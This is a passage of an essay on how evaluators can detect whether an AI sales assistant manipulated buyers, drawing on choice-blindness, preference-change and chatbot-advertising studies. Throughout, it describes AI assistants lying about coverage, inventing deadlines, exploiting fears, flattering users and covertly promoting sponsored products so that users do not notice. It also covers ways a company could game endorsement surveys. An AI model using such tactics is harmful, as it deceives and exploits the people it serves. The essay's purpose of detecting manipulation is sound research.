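Suppose an assistant falsely tells a customer with an old washing machine that no insurer covers machines over five years old. She buys a plan for her newer appliances, and within a month she has decided that old machines aren't worth insuring. She will sincerely endorse her plan, because the lie led her to lower her standard. An evaluator could offer her a plan that covers the old machine. If she switches at once, her earlier endorsement depended on the lie. If she refuses, the lie may have lastingly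 changed what she wants, or she may have worked out that such cover is poor value.

An assistant can also change someone's standards directly. The man who feared another flood might have learned from the assistant that a responsible father insures everything he owns. He will then approve of both the purchase and the fear that led to it. Frankfurt accepted that if someone fully identifies with a desire, it doesn't matter how he came to do so. Many philosophers disagree. Gary Watson objected in 1975 that a desire about one's desires is just another desire, so it has no special claim to represent what the person wants. John Christman later proposed that a desire is a person's own only if she would also accept the process that produced it. An evaluator who adopts Christman's view has to tell people how the assistant influenced them before asking again.

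The most serious problem for the third premise is that when manipulation changes a person's standards, it also produces the endorsement that is supposed to rule manipulation out.

The philosopher L. A. Paul argued in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that some choices, such as having a child, change what a person values in ways she can't foresee. This makes later approval hard to interpret even when no one was manipulated. Suppose an AI system gives someone honest advice about joining a monastery. Whether she joins or stays at home, she may become a person who is glad of her choice. Her later approval is therefore weak evidence that the advice was good, and it would be equally weak if the system had lied to her. This problem affects a few momentous decisions, but a purchase like appliance insurance is unlikely to change what a person values.

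### Defending choices they never made

Psychologists have also found reasons to doubt that people who explain their choices are consulting the standards they used when choosing.

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to choose the more attractive face in each pair. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

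Participants noticed only 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at the time. Including those they mentioned in an interview afterwards, they detected at most 26%. Detection was no better when the two faces looked less alike. The researchers called the effect *choice blindness*.

Many participants gave reasons that could only apply to the face they had rejected, such as a feature the chosen woman didn't have. Raters who didn't know which photographs had been swapped found the explanations for swapped photographs just as confident, detailed and emotional as those for real choices. So a researcher reading the answers to "Why?" in an endorsement survey can't expect invented reasons to sound different from real ones.

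The effect also occurs when people judge text written by AI. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to choose the better of two AI responses and then explain their choice. In 200 trials, the next page presented the response they had rejected as the one they had selected. They failed to notice 91% of these swaps. One participant had preferred an answer linking the name "morning star" to the planet Venus. When the page showed the other answer, which claimed that Lucifer was a planet, the participant praised it as "specific and accurate".

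*Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025) argues that people often notice when their choice is swapped but don't mention it. In the main experiment, 41 participants chose between pairs of photographs on a computer, and eight times each was shown the photograph they hadn't chosen. They reported 56% of the swaps at the time. Afterwards, the researchers explained the trick and asked participants to pick out the swapped pairs from a sheet showing all 30. They correctly identified 84%, including 115 of 135 that they hadn't mentioned earlier. Their pupils had also widened during unreported swaps, which suggests that they were surprised.

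If Grassi and colleagues are right, people know their own minds better than the earlier experiments implied, but their answers to an endorsement survey could still be misleading. Ten participants never reported a swap, although all ten later said they had noticed the false outcomes. Eight of them said they had given reasons for choosing the photograph on the screen. Most of the ten assumed the wrong photographs were part of the experiment. People will apparently defend a choice they know they didn't make if objecting seems awkward or pointless.

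Who asks also affects how people answer. *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness* (Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues, 2025) found that participants were more likely to report a swap when the experimenter seemed less reliable. Customers may similarly hesitate to contradict an assistant they trust, which is one reason to have someone else send the survey.

### What the reasons can reveal

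In these experiments, researchers misled people about what they had chosen. The shop's customers know they bought the plan, but they may still be wrong about why.

*Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026) found that people named urgency as the main factor in whether they wanted AI help with an email, although urgency didn't predict their preferences at all. *First Impressions* (2026) studied decisions in which people saw both AI summaries and information from other users. The summaries were the more influential source about twice as often as participants ranked them that way, and they often influenced people who had marked them as unhelpful. So a buyer who honestly reports that the assistant made no difference to her decision may be wrong.

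The answers to "Why?" are more useful as evidence of what buyers believe. The woman with the old washing machine might write, "Because it will pay for a new washing machine if mine breaks." The researcher can check this against the age limit and see that her endorsement depends on a false belief, but he has to read the transcript to find out where the belief came from. Endorsements that depend on a false belief about something important should go into a separate category, because counting them in the total would reward the shop for its most successful deceptions.

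### Liking what one has chosen

Choosing something may itself make people like it more. In 1956, the psychologist Jack Brehm asked women to rate household products, let them choose one of two to keep, and then asked them to rate the products again. On average, ratings rose for the chosen product and fell for the rejected one. Psychologists took this as evidence that people adjust their preferences to justify a difficult choice.

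Chen and Risen pointed out in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010) that people's ratings of two options could move apart after they chose between them, even if their preferences hadn't changed. Suppose a woman's stable liking is 5.5 out of 10 for a toaster and 4.5 for a kettle. Ratings vary a little from day to day, and she happens to give both a 5 at first. She then chooses the toaster because she likes it more. When she rates them again, her answers will on average be 5.5 and 4.5. Her ratings are now a point apart, but her choice only revealed a preference that her first ratings didn't show.

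*Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm* (Izuma and Murayama, 2013) describes later simulations that produced the same pattern without any real change in preferences. Alós-Ferrer and Shi found an error in Chen and Risen's mathematical proof, although they could recover the result in a particular case (*Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*). The original design is therefore poor evidence for or against the claim that choices change preferences.

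To measure how much choosing itself changes ratings, researchers can have a second group rate everything twice before choosing. Choosing can't have caused any gap between this group's second ratings of the items they later choose and the items they reject. If that gap is 0.6 points in this group and 0.9 points in the group that chose before the second rating, choosing accounts for the 0.3-point difference.

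Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, combined 43 studies, totaling 2,191 participants, that had corrected for the flaw. They found that choosing changed preferences by 0.40 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.49), a small to moderate effect. They found no sign that unpublished negative results explained it.

Alós-Ferrer and Granic (2021), in *Does choice change preferences?*, found no evidence that choosing an option made people prefer it later when real money was at stake. Participants first made eight choices, each between a target lottery and one that was obviously worse or obviously better, which let the researchers randomly determine whether people chose or rejected the targets. Participants then chose between each target and a new lottery that was neither obviously better nor obviously worse. Those who had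 chosen the targets earlier picked them an average of 6.05 times out of eight, compared with 6.02 for those who had rejected them. With 586 people in the analysis, this result makes a large effect unlikely.

The two results are compatible. People don't need to justify taking a lottery that is obviously better, whereas most of the research since Brehm involves choices in which people give something up. Buying insurance is more like the second kind, because the customer gives up €180 for protection she may never use. Some of her later approval may come from having bought the plan, whether or not the assistant manipulated her. A high endorsement rate is therefore weak evidence against manipulation unless it exceeds the rate for a comparable assistant.

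### What waiting can repair

A delay, like a cooling-off period, helps most with influences that wear off, such as an invented deadline. A customer who was lonely or flustered will probably have calmed down after four weeks. Someone who didn't want to disappoint a friendly assistant may find it easier to say no on a stranger's web form.

A delay doesn't correct a buyer's false belief unless the buyer happens to learn the truth. In a hypothetical example, a shop's AI assistant manipulates 100 of 1,000 buyers in three ways, and 90% of the 900 buyers it didn't manipulate endorse their purchase no matter when they are asked.

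| How the assistant manipulated them | Buyers | Endorse on the first day | Endorse after four weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| It invented a deadline. | 40 | 36 | 20 |
| It misled them about the cover. | 40 | 36 | 36 |
| It revived an old fear. | 20 | 18 | 18 |
| All manipulated buyers | 100 | 90 | 74 |

On the first day, endorsement can't distinguish manipulated buyers from genuine ones, since 90% of both groups endorse. After four weeks, 26% of manipulated buyers and 10% of genuine ones don't endorse, which gives a likelihood ratio of 2.6 for manipulation. This improvement comes entirely from the 40 buyers who were told invented deadlines. If the assistant had misled them about the cover instead, endorsement among manipulated buyers would return to 90%. The shop could therefore improve its endorsement rate, like its regret rate, by switching to deceptions that buyers don't discover.

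Distorted preferences lasted longer in some experiments than in others. In *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, a Singaporean replication of the face experiment, people came to prefer the faces they had been led to believe they chose, but the effect lasted only minutes and was gone days or weeks later. In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) secretly altered people's answers to political questions, and the participants' attitudes were still closer to the false answers a week later.

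Sharot, Fleming and colleagues (2012), in *Is Choice-Induced Preference Change Long Lasting?*, had students rate holiday destinations and choose between similar ones. The students still found their chosen destinations more attractive two and a half to three years later, but only if they had made the choice themselves rather than followed a computer's instruction. An assistant that steers a customer while letting her feel that she decided alone might therefore gain more lasting approval than one that openly tells her what to buy. The experiments didn't involve purchases from an AI assistant, so we can't infer from them what delay would work best for the shop.

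A delay also helps little if the buyer keeps talking to the same assistant. That may be hard to avoid with an assistant people use every day for work or company. In the study by Sharma and colleagues, some Claude users kept their false beliefs while Claude continued to agree with them. The evaluator should record how often each buyer used the assistant during the four weeks and what it said about the purchase.

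### Supplying the reasons

A company that wants more endorsements can send buyers reasons to endorse their choice. Its confirmation email might read, "You chose this plan because you value peace of mind." A customer who is asked four weeks later why she chose the plan can easily answer "peace of mind," even if she was thinking only about her washing machine when she chose it.

Getting customers to write the reasons themselves may work even better. In experiments by Strandberg and colleagues, participants' attitudes moved further when they had to argue for the false answers than when they only confirmed them. An assistant that asks, "What do you like most about your new plan?" could have the same effect without making any claim that an auditor could check.

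The auditor can detect supplied reasons with the same random-half test used for reassuring messages. If, for example, 40% of buyers who received the messages mention peace of mind, compared with 8% of the others, and endorsement is also higher among recipients, the messages have changed both the reasons buyers give and their verdict. The messages may still be honest, so the auditor also has to check whether the new reasons are true and matter to the customers who repeat them.

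The shop can also improve its result by surveying only current customers. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 buyers cancel before the survey, and that 30% of them would endorse the purchase, compared with 90% of the 800 who remain. If everyone answers, the full endorsement rate is 78%:

(0.30 × 200 + 0.90 × 800) ÷ 1,000 = 78%

Among current customers, it is 90%. The shop may leave out former customers innocently, since companies often delete them from their mailing lists. But leaving them out also gives the shop a reason to get rid of unhappy buyers just before the survey, perhaps by offering a refund to anyone who complains. Those buyers are better off with the refund, but they should still count in the result, so the protocol draws its sample on the day of purchase.

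## Asking again after the influence is disclosed

The woman with the eight-year-old washing machine can reflect on her purchase for a month without learning that the shop set up the assistant to sell, or that the assistant left out the age limit. In a *disclosure test*, an evaluator tells her how and why the assistant influenced her, then asks whether she stands by her choice.

Asking again after disclosure is a stronger test than asking later whether she regrets her choice, because the evaluator tells her the fact she lacks, whereas regret depends on her finding it out herself. The test can also work for the man who feared another flood, because an evaluator who has read the transcript can show him how the assistant used his fear.

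Experiments suggest that most people can't reliably say whether an assistant manipulated them, although asking buyers would be an easier method because it doesn't require access to the transcript or the shop's instructions.

### Why people can't report manipulation

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, 2,012 regular e-book readers each chose a book to receive from a catalogue of 5,495. The researchers randomly designated a fifth of the books shown to each reader as sponsored, so someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book 20% of the time. Some readers used a search engine, and the rest used a chatbot running on one of five leading models. Afterwards, the researchers asked the readers whether they had noticed any bias.

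| How readers chose their book | Picked a sponsored book | Reported bias |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine that listed sponsored books first | 22.4% | 11.7% |
| Chatbot that listed them first but described all books neutrally | 26.8% | 10.7% |
| Chatbot instructed to promote them | 61.2% | 22.3% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 39.9% |
| Chatbot instructed to promote them without readers noticing | 40.7% | 14.6% |

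Fewer than a quarter of readers noticed the promoting chatbot's bias when it had no labels. Those who did notice were usually right about which books it favoured. The paper also reports a score of 17.9% for how accurately readers identified the promoted books, which counts everyone who noticed nothing as zero.

A report of bias has a likelihood ratio of about 2.1 for the promoting chatbot versus the neutral one. The absence of a report has a ratio of 0.87, so it is almost no evidence that a chatbot is honest. The last two groups took part a couple of weeks after the others, but the differences between them are large. A regulator who ranked the three promoting chatbots by reported bias would put the secretive one first and the labelled one last.

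Tang, Sun and colleagues (*GenAI Advertising*, 2024) found a similar problem with older models. They gave 179 people a chatbot running on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o and told them the study was about the chatbot's personality. For about two thirds of participants, the chatbot worked product recommendations into its answers when they asked for help with, say, a meal plan or a cover letter. Most of them noticed products or brands, but many didn't recognise them as advertising. One said, "I felt like it was just giving suggestions." People rated the chatbot as more credible and helpful with unlabelled advertising than with none.

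When the researchers later brought up advertising in chatbots, many participants called it manipulative or intrusive. Their earlier ratings therefore did not predict what they would think once they knew about the advertising. But the study involved no purchases, so it can't show whether anyone would have reversed one.

Whether people recognise manipulation also doesn't determine whether they resist it. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026) had 150 people plan a trip and research a work presentation with an AI that followed a script of manipulative behaviours. Participants could flag any reply that seemed manipulative, but 80% never flagged any of the scripted manipulations. Flattery and excessive agreement were especially hard to spot. Participants flagged them only 4% of the time and went along with the AI's recommendation 77% of the time.

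Some participants had a browser tool that warned them when it detected manipulation. Simple warnings reduced the share of steered recommendations that people followed from 71.7% to 53.7%, but didn't significantly increase how often they flagged manipulation or their self-reported awareness of it. With only about 30 people in each group, the study could have missed a modest increase in awareness. Even so, an evaluator relying on participants' reports would have missed the benefit of the warnings.

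### What to disclose

An evaluator of the insurance sale could disclose three things, and a change of mind would mean something different after each.

| What the evaluator discloses | Example | What a change of mind suggests |
|---|---|---|
| The motive | "The insurer pays the shop a commission, and the shop set up the assistant to sell." | The buyer had assumed that the advice was impartial. |
| The method | "You mentioned a flood once. The assistant then brought it up five times." | The buyer rejects the way the assistant influenced him. |
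| A missing fact | "The plan doesn't cover machines more than five years old." | The buyer had misunderstood the plan, whether or not anyone manipulated her. |

By asking again after each disclosure, in this order, the evaluator can see which one changed the buyer's mind. The customer who skimmed past the exclusions might withdraw at the last step, but that wouldn't show that the assistant manipulated her, because it had stated the exclusions plainly. The steps can't always be separated, since telling the woman with the old machine that the assistant left out the age limit also tells her that there is one. The evaluator could tell a random half of such buyers only about the age limit, tell the rest that the assistant also left it out, and see whether the second group reacts more strongly.

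An evaluator can usually establish the motive more easily than the method, because she can find it in a commission contract or in the assistant's instructions. Two of the researchers who developed DISARM, an interface that warns people about manipulation during a chat, separately labelled the manipulative tactics in 100 chatbot replies and agreed only moderately. Smith and colleagues report agreement of 0.35 to 0.49, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. A language model that tried the same task hardly agreed with them. For their experiment, the researchers avoided this problem by having the manipulative chatbot record, before each reply, which tactic it planned to use. An outside evaluator will rarely have such a record, so another evaluator may dispute the method she describes to buyers.

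### Christman's condition

The philosophical case for the test comes from John Christman. In 1991 he proposed, roughly, that a desire is a person's own if she didn't resist the way it developed, or wouldn't have resisted had she paid attention to it. He added that her reflection must be minimally rational and free of both self-deception and influences that prevent her from examining herself. In *The Politics of Persons* (2009), he asked instead whether she would feel alienated from the desire itself after reflecting on how it arose.

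The two versions can give different answers because people sometimes reject a method but still want its result. The customer who bought a suitable plan after the assistant invented a midnight price rise may be furious about the lie and still keep the plan. Under the 1991 version, her desire for the plan isn't her own, but under the later version it can be. So an evaluator should ask separately whether she stands by the purchase and whether she accepts how the assistant got her to make it.

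Critics also object that an influence can shape the reflection that is supposed to expose it. The customer who wanted to insure every appliance separately may learn from the evaluator that the assistant calls almost everyone's ideas far-sighted, and still decide that it was right about his. Christman can reply that flattery has distorted the man's reflection, so his approval doesn't count. But the evaluator would then need another way to recognise distorted reflection, and having one might make the test unnecessary.

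Christman's condition concerns what someone would think after adequate reflection, which is hard to measure with a survey taken a minute after she learns that a shop misled her. She may be angry enough to reject a plan she would otherwise want, or too embarrassed to admit a mistake. Asking again a week later would help separate her first reaction from her considered view.

### What people did after learning the truth

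In the e-book experiment, readers who had chosen a book could keep it or take $1 instead. The researchers then explained the purpose of the experiment, told them which books had been sponsored, and offered the same choice again.

| How readers chose their book | Kept the book at first | Then switched to the $1 |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine | 133 of 402 | 10 (8%) |
| Neutral chatbot | 122 of 403 | 14 (11%) |
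| Promoting chatbot | 152 of 404 | 26 (17%) |
| Promoting chatbot with labels | 155 of 400 | 23 (15%) |
| Promoting chatbot told to avoid notice | 154 of 403 | 24 (16%) |

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* reports these results as a fall of about 5 percentage points in the share of readers who kept their book after talking to a promoting chatbot. That makes the effect look smaller than it was, because most readers had already taken the dollar and had no book to give up. About one in six of those who had kept the book switched to the dollar. A few readers in each group switched from the dollar to the book.

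The test still missed many of the people the chatbot had steered. The unlabelled promoting chatbot raised the share of sponsored choices by 34 percentage points compared with the neutral one, so it changed the choices of at least a third of its users. If these people were as likely as the others to keep their book, they made up about 52 of the 152 who kept one. Only 26 of the 152 switched, so at least half of the 52 didn't. The real share is probably higher, because some of those who switched had presumably chosen a book that wasn't promoted. The paper doesn't give separate figures for sponsored and other books.

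The researchers conclude that the chatbots created genuine conviction. They may be right, but readers' only alternative to keeping their book was to exchange it for a dollar, and the average price in the catalogue was $7.40. A reader who would have preferred another book still had good reason to keep this one if it was worth more than $1 to her. Offering to swap it for any other book she had seen would have better tested whether she endorsed the choice.

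Another odd result is that readers who had seen warnings and labels from the start changed their minds about as often as those who hadn't. The researchers suggest that these readers learned more from the final explanation than from the labels. Some readers may also have thought worse of their purchase simply because they heard that they had taken part in a study of manipulation.

Smith and colleagues compared disclosure during a conversation with disclosure afterwards. Their 488 participants asked a chatbot for advice on a topic such as managing money. The chatbot had a hidden objective that was bad for them, such as pushing them toward high-risk decisions. For 238 participants, the DISARM interface showed a warning after the third reply that the chatbot could be manipulative. It also labelled replies that used manipulative tactics, and participants could open them to read about the tactic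 and the hidden incentive behind it. The other 250 saw no warnings.

Participants without warnings moved an average of 15.3 points out of 100 toward the belief the chatbot was promoting, compared with 3.3 points for those with warnings. Both groups became about 11 points more confident in their answers. The increase in confidence therefore did not show which group the chatbot had influenced more.

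The researchers then revealed the hidden objective to everyone and asked them to rate the advice again, from 1 to 7.

| Statement about the advice | No earlier warnings: before and after the reveal | Earlier warnings: before and after the reveal |
|---|---|---|
| It was accurate. | 4.91 → 3.93 | 3.76 → 3.15 |
| It was biased. | 4.30 → 5.28 | 5.55 → 5.85 |
| I plan to act on at least some of it. | 4.24 → 3.63 | 3.23 → 2.81 |

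Among participants who had seen no earlier warnings, the disclosure lowered opinions of the advice more than it lowered the intention to follow it. Even afterward, they were more willing to follow the advice than the warned participants had been before the disclosure, so late disclosure evidently did not work as well as early disclosure.

The researchers didn't ask participants to rate the original belief again after the reveal, so we don't know how much of the 15-point shift remained. They also tested only harmful objectives, and learning that a chatbot had a hidden objective might have lowered people's opinion of good advice just as much.

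### Beliefs that survive the truth

People can keep believing what a source told them even after they accept that it was unreliable. In 1975, Lee Ross, Mark Lepper and Michael Hubbard asked people to tell real suicide notes from invented ones and gave them false feedback on how well they had done. The researchers then explained that they had decided on the feedback in advance. Participants who had been told they did well still rated their own ability higher than those who had been told they did badly.

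One explanation is that people think of reasons why the feedback might be true, and still have those reasons after the feedback is discredited. The man who feared another flood may have spent a month picturing a ruined kitchen. He still has that picture in mind after learning that the assistant raised the subject to sell him a plan, and he may endorse the purchase because of it, in which case the disclosure test would produce a false negative.

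Some people may also keep following advice that they no longer trust. Smith and colleagues cite a 2013 paper in which Sunita Sah, George Loewenstein and Daylian Cain found that disclosing an adviser's conflict of interest can make people more likely to follow advice they distrust. A customer might feel that cancelling would mean accusing a friendly assistant of dishonesty. In the Bayreuth experiment, telling investors beforehand about the bank's interest did not measurably protect them.

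When Ross and his colleagues also explained how beliefs can outlast the evidence for them, participants generally stopped misjudging their own ability. An evaluator could add a similar explanation to a disclosure, but it might encourage people to abandon sound decisions too.

### When the advice was good

Disclosing a motive can discredit sound advice. The customer who read the exclusions and wanted the cover may cancel in annoyance when she hears about the commission, even though it didn't affect her decision to buy. If the evaluator counts her as manipulated, the result is a false positive. The test may also have led her to give up cover she needed.

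To find out how often this happens, the evaluator should disclose the same motive to people who received good advice. The appliance shop could randomly assign customers to its usual assistant or to one that explains the plan fairly, while earning the same commission from both. The disclosure would then be true for every buyer. Some people change their answer just because they are asked again, so another group who bought through the fair assistant would answer the question twice without hearing about the commission.

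Suppose, for simplicity, that the usual assistant manipulates all of its buyers and the fair one manipulates nobody. The results might look like this:

| Assistant | What the evaluator discloses | Buyers who withdraw their endorsement |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulative | The commission | 40% |
| Fair | The commission | 25% |
| Fair | Nothing | 5% |

Without the middle group, the evaluator would compare 40% with 5% and calculate a likelihood ratio of 8. The correct ratio is 40% ÷ 25% = 1.6, because most of the difference comes from people's dislike of commissions. If the assistant had manipulated 100 of 1,000 buyers and the shop used this test on all 1,000, 265 would withdraw, and only 40 of those (15%) would have been manipulated.

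The two assistants may also persuade different people to buy. A manipulative assistant sells to reluctant people who would have refused a fair one, and these buyers may welcome any reason to withdraw. The evaluator should therefore record how many customers each assistant persuaded to buy, as well as how many changed their minds.

The test would be more informative if one option dominated the other, as with the two Bayreuth funds. The chatbot steered some investors toward the better fund and others toward the worse one, so a researcher could truthfully tell both groups, "We instructed the chatbot to steer you toward this fund," and let them switch. The number who left the better fund would indicate how much harm the disclosure does, and the number who stayed in the worse one would indicate how many mistakes it fails to correct.

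### Vague, late and flattering disclosures

A company that writes its own disclosure can make it too vague to change anyone's mind. "We work with partners to bring you relevant offers" may be true, but a buyer can't learn from it that the assistant was instructed to sell her this plan. The company can also make the disclosure easy to miss. In the labelled version of the chatbot that Tang and colleagues tested, a "Sponsored" link in the corner of each advertising reply led to an explanation. About half of the people who could have seen the link said they hadn't noticed it, and only three or four clicked it.

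Even a prominent sponsorship label can leave out how a chatbot steers users. In the e-book experiment, the chatbots praised sponsored books and described them at greater length, but sponsored choices were most strongly associated with the chatbots raising doubts about the other books and describing them flatly. A reader who saw the label knew that someone had paid for one recommendation, but not that the chatbot had talked down the alternatives.

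A late disclosure reaches people when they can no longer act on it. If the shop explains the commission on day 20, after the 14-day withdrawal period has ended, a buyer gains little from deciding she made a mistake. She has also had almost three weeks to think of reasons for her purchase. The evaluator should disclose the influence while buyers can still cancel, and offer to cancel the plan for anyone who no longer wants it. A cancellation is better evidence than an answer on a form, although some people who want to cancel may not do so because they find it a nuisance.

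A *flattering* disclosure presents the influence as a service. The shop might write, "Our assistant chose this plan for you because you take such good care of your home." Language models can write such disclosures without being told to. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, chatbots that had to reveal which books were sponsored occasionally presented the sponsorship as a sign of quality. The assistant that made the sale therefore shouldn't write or deliver the disclosure.

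Wording can also bias the result against the company. A rival that told buyers "this assistant was programmed to manipulate you" could get many of them to renounce a good purchase. An independent evaluator should therefore test several wordings on buyers who used an assistant known to be manipulative and buyers who used one known to be fair. The evaluator should choose the wording that best separates the two groups, because the one that makes the most people withdraw may only be the most alarming. The evaluator should also check that buyers can say who earns money from the sale and what the assistant did to encourage it. Buyers who can't answer haven't taken in the disclosure, so their endorsement is no more informed than before.

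## Comprehension checks

A *comprehension check* is a set of questions about the options, with right and wrong answers, that an evaluator asks a buyer before or after she decides. Unlike regret or approval, her answers can be marked wrong, for example if she misunderstands what her insurance covers. The evaluator can also run the check on the day of the sale, without waiting for her insured washing machine to break down. Its weakness is that people can know a great deal about a product and still have bought it under pressure, or because of the one thing they didn't know.

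### Recall, application and omissions

Recall questions, such as what an appliance insurance plan costs, are the easiest to write. But a buyer can remember a term without seeing what it means for her. She may know that the plan excludes machines over five years old but not know how old her washing machine is, because it came with the house. To test whether she can apply the term, an evaluator would ask what the insurer would pay if that machine broke down next month.

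It is harder to test whether a buyer knows what the assistant left out. If the evaluator writes the questions from the transcript, the woman with the eight-year-old machine may get them all right, because everything the assistant told her was true. The evaluator has to write them from the policy document, and also needs the terms of rival plans, since a buyer can know her own plan perfectly and not know that the shop sells the same cover for €150.

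### A measure from antenatal care

Researchers in medicine have long tried to find out whether people who accept a screening test understand what they have agreed to. Marteau, Dormandy and Michie (2001), in *A measure of informed choice*, define an informed choice as one that rests on relevant knowledge, fits the person's values and leads her to act accordingly. Their Multi-dimensional Measure of Informed Choice has eight questions about knowledge and four about her attitude to taking the test. Researchers also record whether she takes it, and combine the three results like this:

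| Knowledge | Attitude to the test | Takes the test | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Positive | Yes | Informed |
| Good | Negative | No | Informed |
| Good | Positive | No | Uninformed |
| Good | Negative | Yes | Uninformed |
| Poor | Either | Either | Uninformed |

The fourth row could help detect pressure on shoppers. A customer who understands a plan, dislikes it and buys it anyway may have given in to nagging, which a quiz alone would not reveal. This check would miss an assistant that changed the customer's attitude before selling her the plan, so the evaluator should measure attitudes before the conversation.

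*The multi-dimensional measure of informed choice*, a 2002 validation study, involved 225 pregnant women at two British hospitals who had received low-risk results from screening for Down's syndrome. They completed the measure before the test and answered questions about their decision six weeks later. Women whose choices had counted as informed rated their decisions as better informed and better supported than the other women did. Cronbach's alpha was 0.68 for the knowledge questions and 0.78 for the attitude questions, so the answers were reasonably consistent.

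This is modest support because the women were judging their own understanding, and none had received bad news that might have changed their opinion of how they decided. The researchers also had no known cases of manipulation to test the measure on.

The measure is still popular. *Operationalizing and Measuring Informed Choice in Health Care*, a review of earlier reviews, reports that 17 of 33 studies in one review of reproductive screening used it. Critics say it reduces everything to yes or no and ignores whether the person weighed the options. A Dutch version, used in *Informed choice and routinization of the second-trimester anomaly scan*, adds deliberation as a fourth component.

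### Four customers take the test

The appliance shop could adapt the measure by asking its buyers eight questions of its own.

| Question | What it tests |
|---|---|
| How much does the plan cost? | Recall |
| How long does the cover last? | Recall |
| How do you make a claim? | Recall |
| How quickly does the insurer promise to handle claims? | Recall |
| Would the plan pay if your washing machine broke down next month? | Applying the terms |
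| Would a typical repair cost you more or less than the plan? | Applying the terms |
| How old can an appliance be before the plan stops covering it? | A fact the seller may leave out |
| Who earns money if you buy the plan? | A fact the seller may leave out |

The shop could measure attitude as the Dutch study did. Women in that study rated the scan from 1 to 5 on four pairs of opposites, such as "frightening" and "not frightening", and a total above 14 counted as positive. Suppose all four customers from the original example give the plan a total of 16, none of them knows about the commission, and five right answers count as good knowledge.

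| Customer | Recall (out of 4) | Applying the terms (out of 2) | Omitted facts (out of 2) | Total | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the exclusions | 4 | 2 | 1 | 7 | Informed |
| Skimmed past them | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 | Uninformed |
| Has the old washing machine | 4 | 1 | 0 | 5 | Informed |
| Feared another flood | 4 | 2 | 1 | 7 | Informed |

The woman with the old machine passes even though she is wrong about the one thing she bought the plan for. Half of the questions are about facts that helped sell the plan, and her correct answers to those make up for her wrong ones. The shop could fix this by failing anyone who gets the washing-machine question wrong, but the man who feared a flood would still pass.

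### Where to set the pass mark

Medical researchers disagree about how much knowledge is enough. The validation study required more than half of the eight answers to be right. *Choosing between Higher and Lower Resolution Microarrays*, a study of prenatal tests, required five out of seven, which its researchers called a very strict criterion. The Dutch study required four out of six. The protocol for a trial with multiple sclerosis patients, *Evaluator-blinded trial evaluating nurse-led immunotherapy DEcision Coaching*, sets the pass mark at the score that the best 30% of patients reach at the start, so some patients will pass even if the whole group knows little.

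These decisions can affect the result more than people's choices do. In *Attitude, knowledge and informed choice towards prenatal screening for Down Syndrome*, 188 of 275 women acted in line with their attitude to the test, but only 31 of those 188 knew enough to count as informed. In the appliance shop, three of the four customers count as informed with a pass mark of five, and two with a pass mark of six. A company that sets the mark after seeing the scores can therefore largely choose the result it reports.

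### Testing choices instead of knowledge

Some economists measure comprehension by what people would pay, which avoids setting a pass mark. In *Evaluating Deliberative Competence*, Ambuehl, Bernheim and Lusardi (2021) ask each person to value the same payoff twice, once from a complex description like those people meet in real life and once from a simple statement of what they will get. They don't tell participants that the two are equivalent. Someone who fully understands the complex description should value both equally, so any gap reflects a misunderstanding.

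Suppose the complex offer is the proceeds of $10 invested for 36 days at 2% a day, with daily compounding. The investment grows to $10 × 1.02³⁶, or about $20.40, so the simple offer is "$20.40 in 36 days". If someone would pay at most $17 today for the simple offer but only $13 for the complex one, then:

Gap = |$17 − $13| = $4

*Deliberative competence* is the negative of this gap, so the best possible score is zero.

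The gap also indicates what the misunderstanding could cost her. It changes her decision only when the price is between $13 and $17. At $15, for example, she would turn down the complex offer although it is worth $17 to her, and lose $2. The most she can lose is $4, when the price is just above $13. If every price from $0 to $20 is equally likely, the price has a one-in-five chance of falling inside the gap, where she loses $2 on average, so her expected loss is 40 cents. Doubling the gap would double both the chance of a mistake and its average cost, and so quadruple the expected loss.

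This assumes that people want what they choose when the description is simple. They may be too impatient or doubt that the researchers will pay, but such biases affect both valuations. Ambuehl and colleagues prove that, under fairly broad conditions, these biases multiply all the measured losses by roughly the same factor, so researchers can still rank different ways of teaching people. A ranking of two sales assistants could be wrong if one of them also made customers more impatient or afraid.

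An evaluator could use the same method at the appliance shop. The woman with the old machine would pay €180 for the plan as the assistant described it. If she would pay only €50 for "free repairs to your fridge and dishwasher for a year, and nothing for your washing machine", the gap is €130. The method doesn't require her to remember any terms or the evaluator to decide how many right answers are enough. But the evaluator must describe the consequences fairly, which is harder for insurance than for compound interest because nobody knows what will break down.

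### Better scores without better decisions

In an experiment, Ambuehl and colleagues taught people about compound interest with material based on a popular investment book. Only one of the lesson's two versions included practice questions with individual feedback. Both versions raised test scores and made people willing to pay more for investments that earn compound interest. Because people tend to underestimate compound growth, these results made the two versions look about equally successful. But only the version with practice and feedback reduced the average gap between the two valuations.

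To find out why, the researchers separately tested the rhetoric and the explanations in the lesson without practice. A version that kept mainly the rhetoric, such as a remark attributed to Einstein that compound interest is the most powerful force in the universe, raised people's valuations almost as much as the full lesson but hardly changed their test scores. A version with the explanations but no rhetoric improved test scores about as much as the full lesson and left valuations largely unchanged. So although people who took the full lesson learned the facts, that learning was not why they paid more.

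Paying more was also the wrong correction for some of them. In the invented example below, a lesson raises three people's valuations of the complex offer by $4 each. All three value the simple offer at $17.

| How the person judges compound growth at first | Complex offer, before and after | Gap, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Underestimates it | $13 → $17 | $4 → $0 |
| Judges it correctly | $17 → $21 | $0 → $4 |
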